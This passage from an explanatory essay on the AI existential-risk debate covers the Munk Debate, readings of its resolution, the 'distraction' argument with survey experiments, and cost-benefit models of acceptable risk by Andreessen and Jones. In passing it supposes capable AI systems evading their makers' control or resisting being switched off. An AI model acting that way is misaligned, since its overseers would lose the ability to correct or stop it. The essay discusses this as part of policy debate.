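His opponents disputed both safeguards. Tegmark thought step-by-step improvement worked for less powerful inventions but would not work for one whose first serious failure might be the last. He also thought companies had already shown they would not hold back. Researchers had warned for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to code or teaching them to manipulate people, and commercial pressure had led companies to do all three. Bengio compared AI companies with fossil-fuel companies that hid the harm they did. In Ynetnews' *'Trust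 me, I'm an AI expert'*, Erez Firt of the University of Haifa pointed to Chernobyl, sunken submarines and contaminated baby formula, all products of people who meant to build something safe. He also doubted that a machine without a human body or upbringing would have human emotions that people could use to control it.

Byrnes thought his biggest disagreement with LeCun was technical. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to build a subservient human-level AI, but Byrnes expected the same design to produce machines that pursued their own interests with no regard for people. Byrnes argued that if LeCun changed his mind about this, he would have to give up much of the rest of his case too, because good people cannot defend themselves with powerful, obedient AI if nobody knows how to make it. This engineering question is a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the dispute.

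*Munk Debate on AI* (2025), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, takes the danger seriously but suggests that LeCun's approach may be the most realistic. It describes him as a supporter of safety work who wants it to proceed by trial and improvement. Mitchell was also optimistic, but because she expected governments to regulate AI successfully, as they had regulated genetic engineering.

### The numbers

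The speakers gave very few probabilities of catastrophe, and the figures that circulated afterwards can mislead. Von Wendt's summary table originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%, which Bengio corrected in the comments. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers in reinforcement learning, a method of training machines by trial and error. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety. The original figure is therefore not Bengio's p(doom), because the arrival of superhuman AI is only the first premise of the argument for existential risk.

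| Speaker | Chance of existential catastrophe | When machines might match or surpass people |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | "Not zero percent" on stage; above 10% in von Wendt's table | Cited others who expected it within one or two years |
| Bengio | No figure; the 10% to 50% was for superhuman AI | A few years to a few decades |
| LeCun | "Negligible"; von Wendt reports a comparison with an asteroid strike | "Many years", or five to twenty according to Byrnes |
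| Mitchell | Declined to give a figure | Not in the foreseeable future |

The 10% figure attributed to Tegmark is also doubtful. Video Highlight's summary doesn't include it, though a summary could have left it out. Von Wendt describes the figure as "high enough to be concerned", which may be his own reading of Tegmark's position. On stage, Tegmark made a much weaker claim: "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent."

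Von Wendt also reports that Tegmark put the risk in LeCun's asteroid comparison at one in 100 million. He thought Mitchell's estimate was obviously even lower, but he was guessing. In the machine summary, a speaker who is probably Mitchell concedes that nobody can claim the risk is zero and calls it quite low.

If LeCun meant the comparison literally, someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks it is ten million times more likely than he does. Differences in values could hardly offset a gap that large. At one in 100 million, the pause in the earlier invented example would save less than one expected life, so it would be worthwhile only if it had almost no downsides. But LeCun probably used the asteroid to convey that he was not worried, and calculating with the exact figure may treat his words as more precise than he intended.

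### Three readings of the resolution

The claim that AI "poses an existential threat" can mean that catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, or that it is likely unless somebody prevents it.

If the resolution means only that catastrophe is possible, the supporters won easily. The sceptics accepted that they could not disprove the scenarios, and "negligible" does not mean zero. Another commenter under von Wendt's post advised future debaters to tell the audience at the start that they had only "a low bar" to cross. But on this reading almost any powerful technology poses an existential threat, and a vote for the resolution is weak evidence of what the voter fears.

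Neither Tegmark nor Bengio tried to prove that catastrophe is likely, which is one way to read the motion. Bengio said that superhuman AI might be decades away and that regulation and research could improve the odds. Tegmark said he still had hope for an amazing future with advanced AI.

The third reading fits Bengio best. He pointed out on stage that LeCun kept proposing solutions, "which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed." Byrnes compares LeCun to an outside observer who truthfully says that fires rarely spread through modern cities. He compares Bengio to a fire chief who says, just as truthfully, that fires are an extremely serious problem, because they spread so rarely only as long as the fire department does its work.

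Some invented numbers show how far this reconciles them. Suppose two people agree that superhuman AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if nobody takes precautions. One is 80% confident that precautions will succeed, which leaves a 10% risk. The other is 99% confident, which leaves a 0.5% risk. They still agree that AI is a threat unless people prevent the harm, so the first can say "we must solve it" and the second "we will solve it" without contradiction. Their remaining disagreement is about how likely the precautions are to succeed.

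The asteroid figure is harder to fit into this picture. Precautions could fail only once in 50 million cases if they were to reduce a 50% probability to one in 100 million. LeCun relied on two precautions, a safe design and a refusal to build anything unsafe. If they were equally reliable, each could fail only about once in every 7,000 times people depended on it. That would be a lot of confidence to have in a design he had not tested. He more probably thought the danger was small even without special precautions. He told Griffiths that dangerous machines would not come about by default through carelessness, and if he meant this strictly, he rejected the resolution on the third reading too. His "we will solve it" is compatible with Bengio's "we must", but some of his other beliefs are incompatible with it.

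The organisers could have removed some of the ambiguity. Griffiths read out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which specifies how bad the outcome must be but not how probable. Munk Debates wrote on the event's page that people "could" lose control of AI in the "not-so-distant future", which suggests the weakest reading but adds a time limit the resolution lacks.

Mitchell had faced Stuart Russell in an earlier Munk debate, in February 2021, on a different motion. That motion called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). The supporter had to show that AI ranked with other great dangers, so a probability just above zero would not have been enough to win.

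### How the speakers changed the subject

Byrnes thought the two sides talked past each other in five ways. The first, which he considered minor, was the argument over whether a problem counts as a threat if people will solve it. He sided with the resolution, and the second half of his analysis is about how to change the sceptics' minds, but he criticised both sides.

His second complaint is that all four speakers drifted into arguing about dates and language models, which the resolution doesn't mention. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Mitchell's doubts about the foreseeable future therefore don't refute the resolution as worded, although they are a good reason to put the matter aside for now. Byrnes also thought Bengio had nearly conceded that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving within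 twenty years. Bengio did not believe this, as his interview shows. He wanted safety work to begin at once whether the machines were three years away or thirty, because governments had taken decades to do very little about climate change.

The third complaint is that speakers on both sides made real arguments, but in ways that also encouraged the audience to feel warmly or coldly towards AI in general. In reply to a reader, Byrnes gave an example of what this obscures. AI might cause one existential catastrophe and prevent another, and he thought people should estimate the two chances separately. Someone who thinks both are high has good reason to look for ways to make AI safer rather than simply be for or against it.

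Fourth, the speakers shifted from debating whether the danger exists to debating what governments should do about it. Byrnes's own views show that these questions are separate. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years at more than 10%, but he weakly opposed the proposed ban on large training runs. Under the separation test, he shared a high estimate with many supporters of a pause but disagreed with them about the policy. He did not explain why in that analysis, so we cannot tell from it whether his reason was his values or a belief that a ban would not work.

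Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objected that this argument assumes the resolution is false, since a real 10% chance of extinction would deserve attention even if discussing it distracted people from those harms.

### Facts, words and policies

The four speakers disagreed mostly about factual questions. Mitchell disagreed with the other three about whether machines could surpass people within a few decades. LeCun disagreed with Tegmark and Bengio about whether engineers could make such machines obedient, whether companies would abandon a profitable but unsafe design, and whether defenders with AI would stay ahead of attackers. Evidence bears on all of these questions, although some of it might arrive too late to be useful.

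Tegmark and LeCun's exchange over "not zero" and "negligible" was largely about wording. A probability of one in 100 million is both, so each could have accepted the other's sentence without changing his mind about AI. Whether a danger still counts as a threat if people are going to deal with it was also partly a question of wording, as Bengio's remark to LeCun showed.

The two teams were closer on policy than the resolution suggests. Bengio wanted regulation, and Mitchell was optimistic about it. LeCun accepted that developers should test systems before releasing them, though he had told the reporters in Paris that it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". They clearly disagreed about a pause, which Tegmark and Bengio had called for in March, and about whether companies should publish their most powerful systems for anyone to use and modify. *Munk Debate on AI* proposes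 both questions as better resolutions than the one debated.

LeCun wanted future AI to be open like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing to it and checking it, because he thought this would make it trustworthy. Tegmark feared that someone who wanted to kill people would get hold of an open superintelligence. They could disagree about this even with the same values, because LeCun expected the many well-meaning users to be able to stop the few dangerous ones and Tegmark did not.

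## Present harms against future catastrophe

Many critics of the Letter and the Statement made the *distraction argument*, that talk of extinction was itself harmful because it drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. They spent little time on when superintelligence might arrive or whether it would obey. The argument combines several claims, only one of which is about how likely a catastrophe is.

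### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

Timnit Gebru and her three co-authors made an early and detailed argument about present harms in their reply, nine days after the date on the Letter. The summary DAIR posted with the reply attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes critics of the letter on the three harms they considered most pressing. Companies exploit workers and take huge amounts of data to make products that enrich a handful of firms. Synthetic media reproduce existing oppression and make it harder to know what to believe. Power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which deepens inequality. Companies could do all of this with 2023 systems, so a reader can accept the list without relying on any forecast about smarter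 machines.

The four researchers also proposed remedies for existing systems. In passages quoted in Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (2023), they asked for regulation that would make clear when people are looking at synthetic media and force companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They wanted companies that build and deploy these tools to be responsible for making them safe and accountable for what the tools produce. The Letter's signatories had asked for watermarks, outside audits and liability too, so the two lists overlap a good deal. The researchers pointed out that they had themselves recommended watermarking in 2021.

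They complained, in remarks quoted by Fox Business, that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what automated systems can do and deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. They objected to the promise of a "flourishing" future as much as to the threat of a catastrophic one, and considered both fantasies. They also rejected the idea that society should adapt to whatever a few privileged people decided to build. In their view, companies choose to race towards larger models for profit, and governments can change those choices, but a pause by itself would only slow the race.

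They blamed the Letter's priorities on *longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority because far more people may live then than now. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, many experts had noticed that several of the Letter's organisers and supporters held this view.

### *Nature* and Melanie Mitchell

In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price criticised it at length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). As he quotes them, the editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential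 Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues 2025) reports that the editors also worried that nations might race each other to build AI, including AI weapons, and that a narrow group of executives and technologists might dominate the discussion of how to regulate it.

Before the Munk Debate, where she used the distraction argument, Melanie Mitchell told The Hub that AI could magnify disinformation in an already polarised society, reinforce biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this was existential. She also worried that talk of extinction could distort how people think about AI and cost humanity some of its benefits, and she said it was "great marketing" to claim your system could destroy humanity. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she called that prospect "very unlikely and speculative" and said that focusing on it distracts from what matters now.

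### Four claims in one complaint

Mitchell made two separate claims in her answer to *El País*: that the catastrophe is improbable, and that discussing it uses up attention. Other critics made two other claims.

The claim about probability is that a future catastrophe is too unlikely to matter. The four Stochastic Parrots authors implied it when they called digital minds "imaginary". Bender and Alex Hanna also implied it in Scientific American, where they contrasted wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and wage theft with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". If this claim is true, the rest of the distraction argument is hardly needed, because attention to a danger that will never occur is wasted whether or not it would otherwise have gone to somebody in need.

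The claim about values is that people suffering now are more entitled to help than people who might suffer later. Margaret Mitchell came close to making this claim when she told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Someone could agree with her and still think a catastrophe is quite likely.

The claim about *attention* is a factual claim about politics: that newspapers, legislatures and foundations have limited time and money, and that talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise go to present harms.

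The claim about *power* is that talk of future catastrophe raises the standing of the people who voice it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published on the website fast.ai the day after the Statement, argues that the greatest dangers of technology have come from people who used their control of it to gather wealth and power. On this argument, the industry leaders who signed the Statement were the people best placed to do so again.

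| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability: catastrophe is too unlikely to matter | Progress stops well short of human ability, or makers can reliably correct and stop very capable systems | Capable systems evade their makers' control, or give one person real help towards a weapon of mass killing |
| Values: present victims come first | An argument for this order that works even if catastrophe is fairly likely | Cases in which its defenders themselves put preventing a future disaster first |
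| Attention: present harms lose out | Less coverage, law or money for present harms than there would have been without the extinction talk | As much or more of these, after allowing for the general growth of interest in AI |
| Power: the talk benefits those who voice it | Firms that warn of extinction gain investment, influence or lighter rules because of the warnings | The warnings lead to binding rules that the same firms resist |

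The row on values lists no experiment because no discovery about AI could show whom to help first. We could still test whether a particular critic relies on this claim by asking if they would keep the same priorities after coming to believe that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone. If their priorities would change, they were relying on the probability being low. A critic who would keep the same priorities but supports expensive precautions against nuclear war needs some other reason for treating the two dangers differently.

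Someone can also accept the last two claims and reject the first two. They might think that extinction is the most serious problem AI poses, but that warnings about it are diverting money and enriching OpenAI. It would then be sensible to discuss the risk differently, perhaps with fewer chief executives involved.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. Their first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

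- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate public discussion of policy while they call for self-regulation;
- it lets companies frame that discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future systems.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises. For each effect, the philosophers then asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

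Investment did grow. They cite $25.2 billion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), nearly eight times the 2022 amount. But they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Some of the new money could also pay for work on present problems.

AI executives are prominent too, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the Statement. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their own industries, usually by playing down the dangers. AI executives' prominence is therefore more likely to come from their wealth and existing influence than from anything they say about extinction.

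The philosophers point out that companies respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator were unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. A company that hoped to profit from fear of AI would have little reason to prevent such reports.

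The evidence on legislation comes mainly from the United States. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill might burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive.

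The philosophers also doubt the second premise, because one cause can sometimes gain attention without another losing it. They concede that there may be some distraction. Cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data makes sense as a response to present harms, for example, but someone worried about a rogue superintelligence might think it useless and spend the money elsewhere. Overall, they find the argument's claims "largely unsupported".

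Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Letter. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Pichai's reaction to one embarrassing product is little evidence of what executives discuss with ministers. The philosophers also remark that there is no evidence that extinction talk increased investment, but this is weaker than evidence that it didn't.

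The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to refute than necessary. Its first premise is that the discussion has all four effects, so disproving any one of them refutes the premise. A critic could change the premise to say that the discussion has at least one of these effects, and a defender of the Letter would then have to disprove all four.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the complaint people made. The conclusion is that discussing catastrophe distracts from present harms, not that this is bad. A critic who objects to the distraction must also argue that present harms deserve the attention more, either because catastrophe is so unlikely or because present victims come first. The argument about attention therefore still depends on arguments about probability or values.

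### Three experiments on individual readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test whether headlines about extinction make readers care less about bias or misinformation.

They divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read five about its immediate harms, and one read five about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

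In the first study, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons instead rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The researchers suspected that the "capability" question had mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the third study, in June, they had 4,800 Americans rate all three separately.

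The extinction headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. On the capability question it rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could easily be chance. The result that best fits the distraction argument came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the drop had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance.

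The third study was larger and did not reproduce the drop. The rating rose by 0.11 points, which is not a statistically significant change. The margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as the second study's is unlikely, at least among Americans.

In every group of the third study, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and as more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about the same. Few people can think that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software, so participants probably gave both a high score on a scale that stops at ten. The ratings are useful for detecting whether concern rises or falls, but they cannot show how anyone would weigh one harm against the other.

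### What happens to agendas and budgets

A critic can accept all these results and still claim that extinction talk draws attention away from present harms. Someone who reads five headlines and answers a questionnaire can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee with ten hearings to schedule, a foundation with a fixed budget or a newspaper with one front page has to choose among them. Extinction talk could push present harms off all their agendas without changing what any reader thinks about bias. Meredith Whittaker was talking about the public debate when she complained to Fast Company Middle East that statements about future systems distracted from job losses, copyright infringement and invasions of privacy.

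Swoboda and colleagues rely here on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which compared policy, Google searches and grants before and after that spring's warnings. Searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose afterwards. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. The League's grant was more than twice the size of its 2021 grant, which covered five years.

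The search data contain one possible exception. In a rough statistical model, higher interest in existential risk was associated with lower interest in copyright, but also with higher interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Both effects were modest, and the estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, which is implausible in a year when AI was constantly in the news. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the August awards may reflect priorities from before the Letter.

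None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles about AI one year, 50 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 100 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms doubled, but its share fell from a half to a third. If the extinction warnings helped bring about the extra coverage, coverage of present harms gained from them. If the paper would have run 300 articles anyway, the warnings may have taken space from present harms. The total matters more when attention to AI can grow, and the share matters more when attention is fixed, as with a committee's hours.

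The clearest case of an agenda that favoured discussion of extinction risk is the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. Its organisers had explained that other international and national bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about climate summits, where delegates discuss global warming and leave local air pollution to others.

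According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. The analysis supports this shift because resources are limited. That argument shares the critics' assumption that work on existential risk competes with work on present harms. But the shift also shows that officials who had taken up extinction risk in 2023 could drop it within two years.

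Better evidence would come from decisions that visibly replaced one cause with another. If a foundation closed a programme on discriminatory software and cited the danger of extinction in its minutes as the reason, that would support the critics more strongly than any amount of search data. A few such cases would still not show that diversion was common.

### Who gains from the warnings

Whittaker also pointed out that some signatories of the Statement were among the few people able to stop the work they were warning about. She compared them to an American president publicly asking someone to issue an executive order. The comparison suggests that these executives did not mean what they signed.

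Another explanation is that an executive who believes AI might kill everyone may also believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. That executive would keep building while asking for rules that bind everybody. A cynic who wanted attention and expected no rules would do the same. The two would behave differently once a government proposed a strict, enforceable rule that covered all their competitors, because only the cynic would have a reason to fight it.

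Newsom's veto also bears on *Nature*'s charge that the image of an all-powerful machine weakens arguments for regulation. Fear of catastrophe had led to a bill on the largest models that reached the governor, and one objection to it was the burden it would place on AI companies. Because he vetoed the bill, companies never bore that burden.

Companies can also gain from playing down future risks. Swoboda and colleagues report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of "futuristic" predictions. Meta had an obvious interest in avoiding limits on more powerful models. Self-interest is therefore as much a reason to doubt Clegg's reassurance as Sam Altman's warning. It is better to check both claims against independent evidence, since a warning can be true even if it is profitable.

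### Eight billion living people

Accusing people who fear extinction of longtermism makes the dispute look like one about values. If that fear made sense only to people who care about trillions of unborn descendants, anyone who put living people first could dismiss it.

Even someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to worry about extinction if they believe there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. About eight billion people are alive, so that chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone yet to be born. Price argues along these lines without appealing to distant generations, comparing the seven astronauts who died in the space shuttle *Challenger* with "eight billion, not to mention the future of the biosphere".

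At much lower probabilities, the case for spending heavily on prevention can depend on whether future people are counted. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100 million, as in the asteroid comparison, the expected loss among the living is 80 deaths, which would not justify much disruption. Counting eight trillion future people as well raises the expected loss to more than 80,000. So people who think catastrophe is extremely unlikely are right that only a longtermist would spend heavily on preventing it, but it is a mistake to assume that those who are worried share this low estimate.

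Most of the prominent people who warned of catastrophe did not base their case on future generations. Bengio thought superhuman AI could arrive in as little as a few years, and LeCun told Griffiths that Geoffrey Hinton had come to expect human-level AI in perhaps 20 years. A catastrophe on that schedule would kill people who were already alive in 2023. Some also cared about later generations. Max Tegmark told Griffiths that he wanted an amazing future "not just for our kids but for all future generations". This may have made him more determined, but his argument did not depend on it.

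A critic can still object to the figure of 80 million in several ways.

The obvious response is to reject the 1% figure, either because it is too high or because nobody is in a position to give such a number. The dispute is then about probability again, and about how much evidence such a claim needs.

Anyone who counts only people already alive should also use a smaller number for later dates. Somebody aged 40 in 2023 would be 97 in 2080. If the catastrophe comes late in the century, many of the eight billion people alive in 2023 will have died of other causes, and most of the victims will have been born after the Letter, though they would be our children and grandchildren rather than digital beings in the far future.

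A further objection is that the value of any effort, like that of the pause, depends on how much of the risk it removes. A research programme that removed one millionth of a 1% risk of extinction would save 80 expected lives. A programme of the same cost that prevented 200 deaths from faulty medical software would do more for people alive today, even though faulty software is by far the smaller problem. If the research removed a ten-thousandth of the risk, it would save 8,000 expected lives and be the better choice. Two people who accept the 1% could easily disagree about which fraction is closer to the truth.

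Other critics reject the whole method of adding up expected deaths. When police arrest someone because of a false face match, that person has suffered a definite wrong, and particular companies and officials are responsible for it. Many people think stopping such wrongs should come before guarding against disasters that may never happen, especially when the victims were already badly off and others collected the profits. This is a disagreement about values, and people can hold this view while accepting that catastrophe is possible.

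The argument for putting present harms first is stronger when the chance of extinction is remote than when it is 1%. A 1% chance of extinction gives each person a 1% chance of being killed, so the objection to imposing risks on people without their consent applies to it too. If the chance is one in 100 million, each person has almost no complaint about it, and someone wrongly arrested has a much stronger one.

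### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers think it is a mistake to set the two kinds of harm against each other, because present harms can lead to catastrophe. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the Letter also cited, co-wrote a 2022 paper on existing and near-term AI as a contributor to existential risk. It argued that the widespread use of AI could affect people's decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters, in remarks that Fox Business carried.

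Dori-Hacohen fits neither camp. She took existential risk seriously enough to write about it and agreed with some of the Letter, but she objected to how it used her research. She also complained that other important risks don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

The reply on fast.ai argues that a "rogue human" with AI's help will probably be able to do whatever a rogue machine might one day do, and much earlier. It therefore gives priority to controlling people who use AI negligently or maliciously, which it says would reduce both present harm and the danger of something worse. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* also accepts that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety are genuine concerns, though not in the way the Letter implied.

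People on the other side drew similar connections. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in August 2023, Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who work on AI safety, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh on *path dependence*, the idea that decisions about technology now can narrow people's choices later. For instance, a government that lets a few firms gather enormous power this decade may find it harder to restrain them when their systems are more dangerous.

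If present harms and future catastrophe are connected closely enough, the more exotic scenarios may need no extra resources. Swoboda and colleagues call this the *argument from human frailty*. The argument is that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, short-sighted or malicious, and society has good reasons to restrain those failings anyway, so work on superintelligence adds little.

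They reply that one may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also share Tegmark's worry that the first serious failure might be the last. And if any harm from technology can eventually be traced to human frailty, the advice to reduce human frailty is true but useless.

Some measures would do more than others to address both present harms and the risk of future catastrophe. Making companies liable for what their systems produce gives them a reason to prevent both discrimination and dangerous misuse. Under the disclosure rules that the Stochastic Parrots authors wanted, regulators would see what goes into the largest models, but they could not tell from a list of training data whether a model would resist being switched off.

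## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

Unlike liability and disclosure rules, a pause would stop companies from building stronger systems, so it would also delay whatever benefits those systems could bring. Estimates of how much risk those benefits could justify range from 97% down to one in a billion per year.

### Andreessen's case for speed

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation" to ourselves, our children and our future. One of his two factual premises is that the benefits are enormous. He argued that intelligence improves almost everything in life, from health to income, and that AI would add to it, bringing new medicines and perhaps the greatest economic boom in history.

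Andreessen also argued that AI will not decide to kill anyone. He called the fear a "category error" because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He accepted that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would misuse AI, and that China might come to dominate it, but he treated both dangers as further reasons to develop AI quickly. He wanted to counter misuse with existing laws and defensive AI, and to prevent Chinese dominance by building faster than China.

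Andreessen stated the moral premise most bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that slowing AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his reason for expecting such deaths. He argued that medicine is still in "the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

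Many people would deny that delaying a cure is as bad as killing the patients. But even someone who agrees with Andreessen on this must apply the same standard to deaths that AI causes. Another Fortune (2023) article raised this objection with a question about the lives AI might end.

A rough calculation shows that Andreessen's moral premise rules out a pause only when combined with his premise that the danger is negligible. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If we assume, very generously to Andreessen, that advanced AI will prevent all these deaths and that a six-month pause delays this by six months, the pause would result in about 31 million deaths, or 0.4% of the eight billion people alive. If a death from delay is exactly as bad as a death from AI, the pause is still worthwhile if it lowers the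 chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would need the pause to remove only about a twenty-fifth of the danger, while someone who puts it at 0.1% could not justify the pause even if it removed the danger entirely.

### The long "AI summer"

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter thought society could pause and still have the benefits of AI. They looked forward to a long "AI summer", a play on the "AI winters" in which interest and funding collapsed. Society would enjoy the systems it already had and adapt to them, while developers made those systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Max Tegmark made a related point to American senators that autumn, writing in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* that building the most powerful system does not always mean building the one that serves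 people best.

On this view a pause does little harm, because people get most of the benefits anyway and the rest arrive later. Part of the disagreement with Andreessen is therefore about a factual question, how much good existing systems could do without more powerful successors. But delay harms some people more than others. For someone who will die next spring without a new cancer drug, a year's delay is as bad as a permanent ban, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait.

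The Letter's precedents also fit poorly with the "summer". Its footnote on technologies that society has paused lists human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. Nobody expects the pause on human cloning to end after a few months of safety work. One of the ways a pause on AI could go wrong, according to Bostrom, is that a short moratorium might become permanent. The world would then miss out on everything that more advanced AI could have done.

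### Jones's limit

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how a person's values determine the largest risk worth taking. He presented the idea in a lecture on 26 May 2023, four days before the Statement (Markus’ Academy, 2025). In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who wants the best expected outcome for everyone and must decide whether to use an advanced AI that could either make people much richer or kill everyone at once.

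Let V0 be the value of the future without the AI, let V1 be its value with an AI that works, and count extinction as zero. If the probability of extinction is δ, using the AI is worth (1 − δ)V1 on average. That is better than V0 as long as

δ < 1 − V0/V1.

If a future with AI would be twice as good as one without it, the planner should accept a risk of up to 50%. If it would be 5% better, the limit is just under 5%. Like the threshold probability for a pause, this limit depends on what the planner cares about.

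How much risk the benefits of AI could justify depends crucially on how much extra money helps people who are already comfortable. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of someone's spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they are. If γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

Jones assumes that an average American values a year of life at about six times what they spend in a year, roughly $250,000 against $40,000. With γ = 2, this puts wellbeing today at 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7, so even unlimited wealth could make a year of life only a sixth better. He also counts each future year for about 2% less than the one before, half of it because people die and half because the planner gives later benefits less weight. With growth of 2% a year and no AI, the whole future is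 worth 325 on this scale. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow would raise that to 350, so the limit on acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. An AI that raised growth to 10% a year would bring the total to 342, for a limit of 4.9%.

Longer lives raise the limit far more. If the AI that brings 10% growth also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the future is worth 458 and the limit rises to 29%. People soon run out of things worth buying, but in Jones's model an extra year of good life doesn't lose its value in the same way.

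| How fast extra wealth stops mattering | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Quickly (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Very quickly (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

People can thus agree on a forecast and draw opposite conclusions from it. A later version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also covers how much risk a planner should tolerate, reports that the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about three percentage points. If the AI would bring 10% growth but not lengthen lives, a planner with γ = 2 should accept a 3% risk and one with γ = 3 should refuse it.

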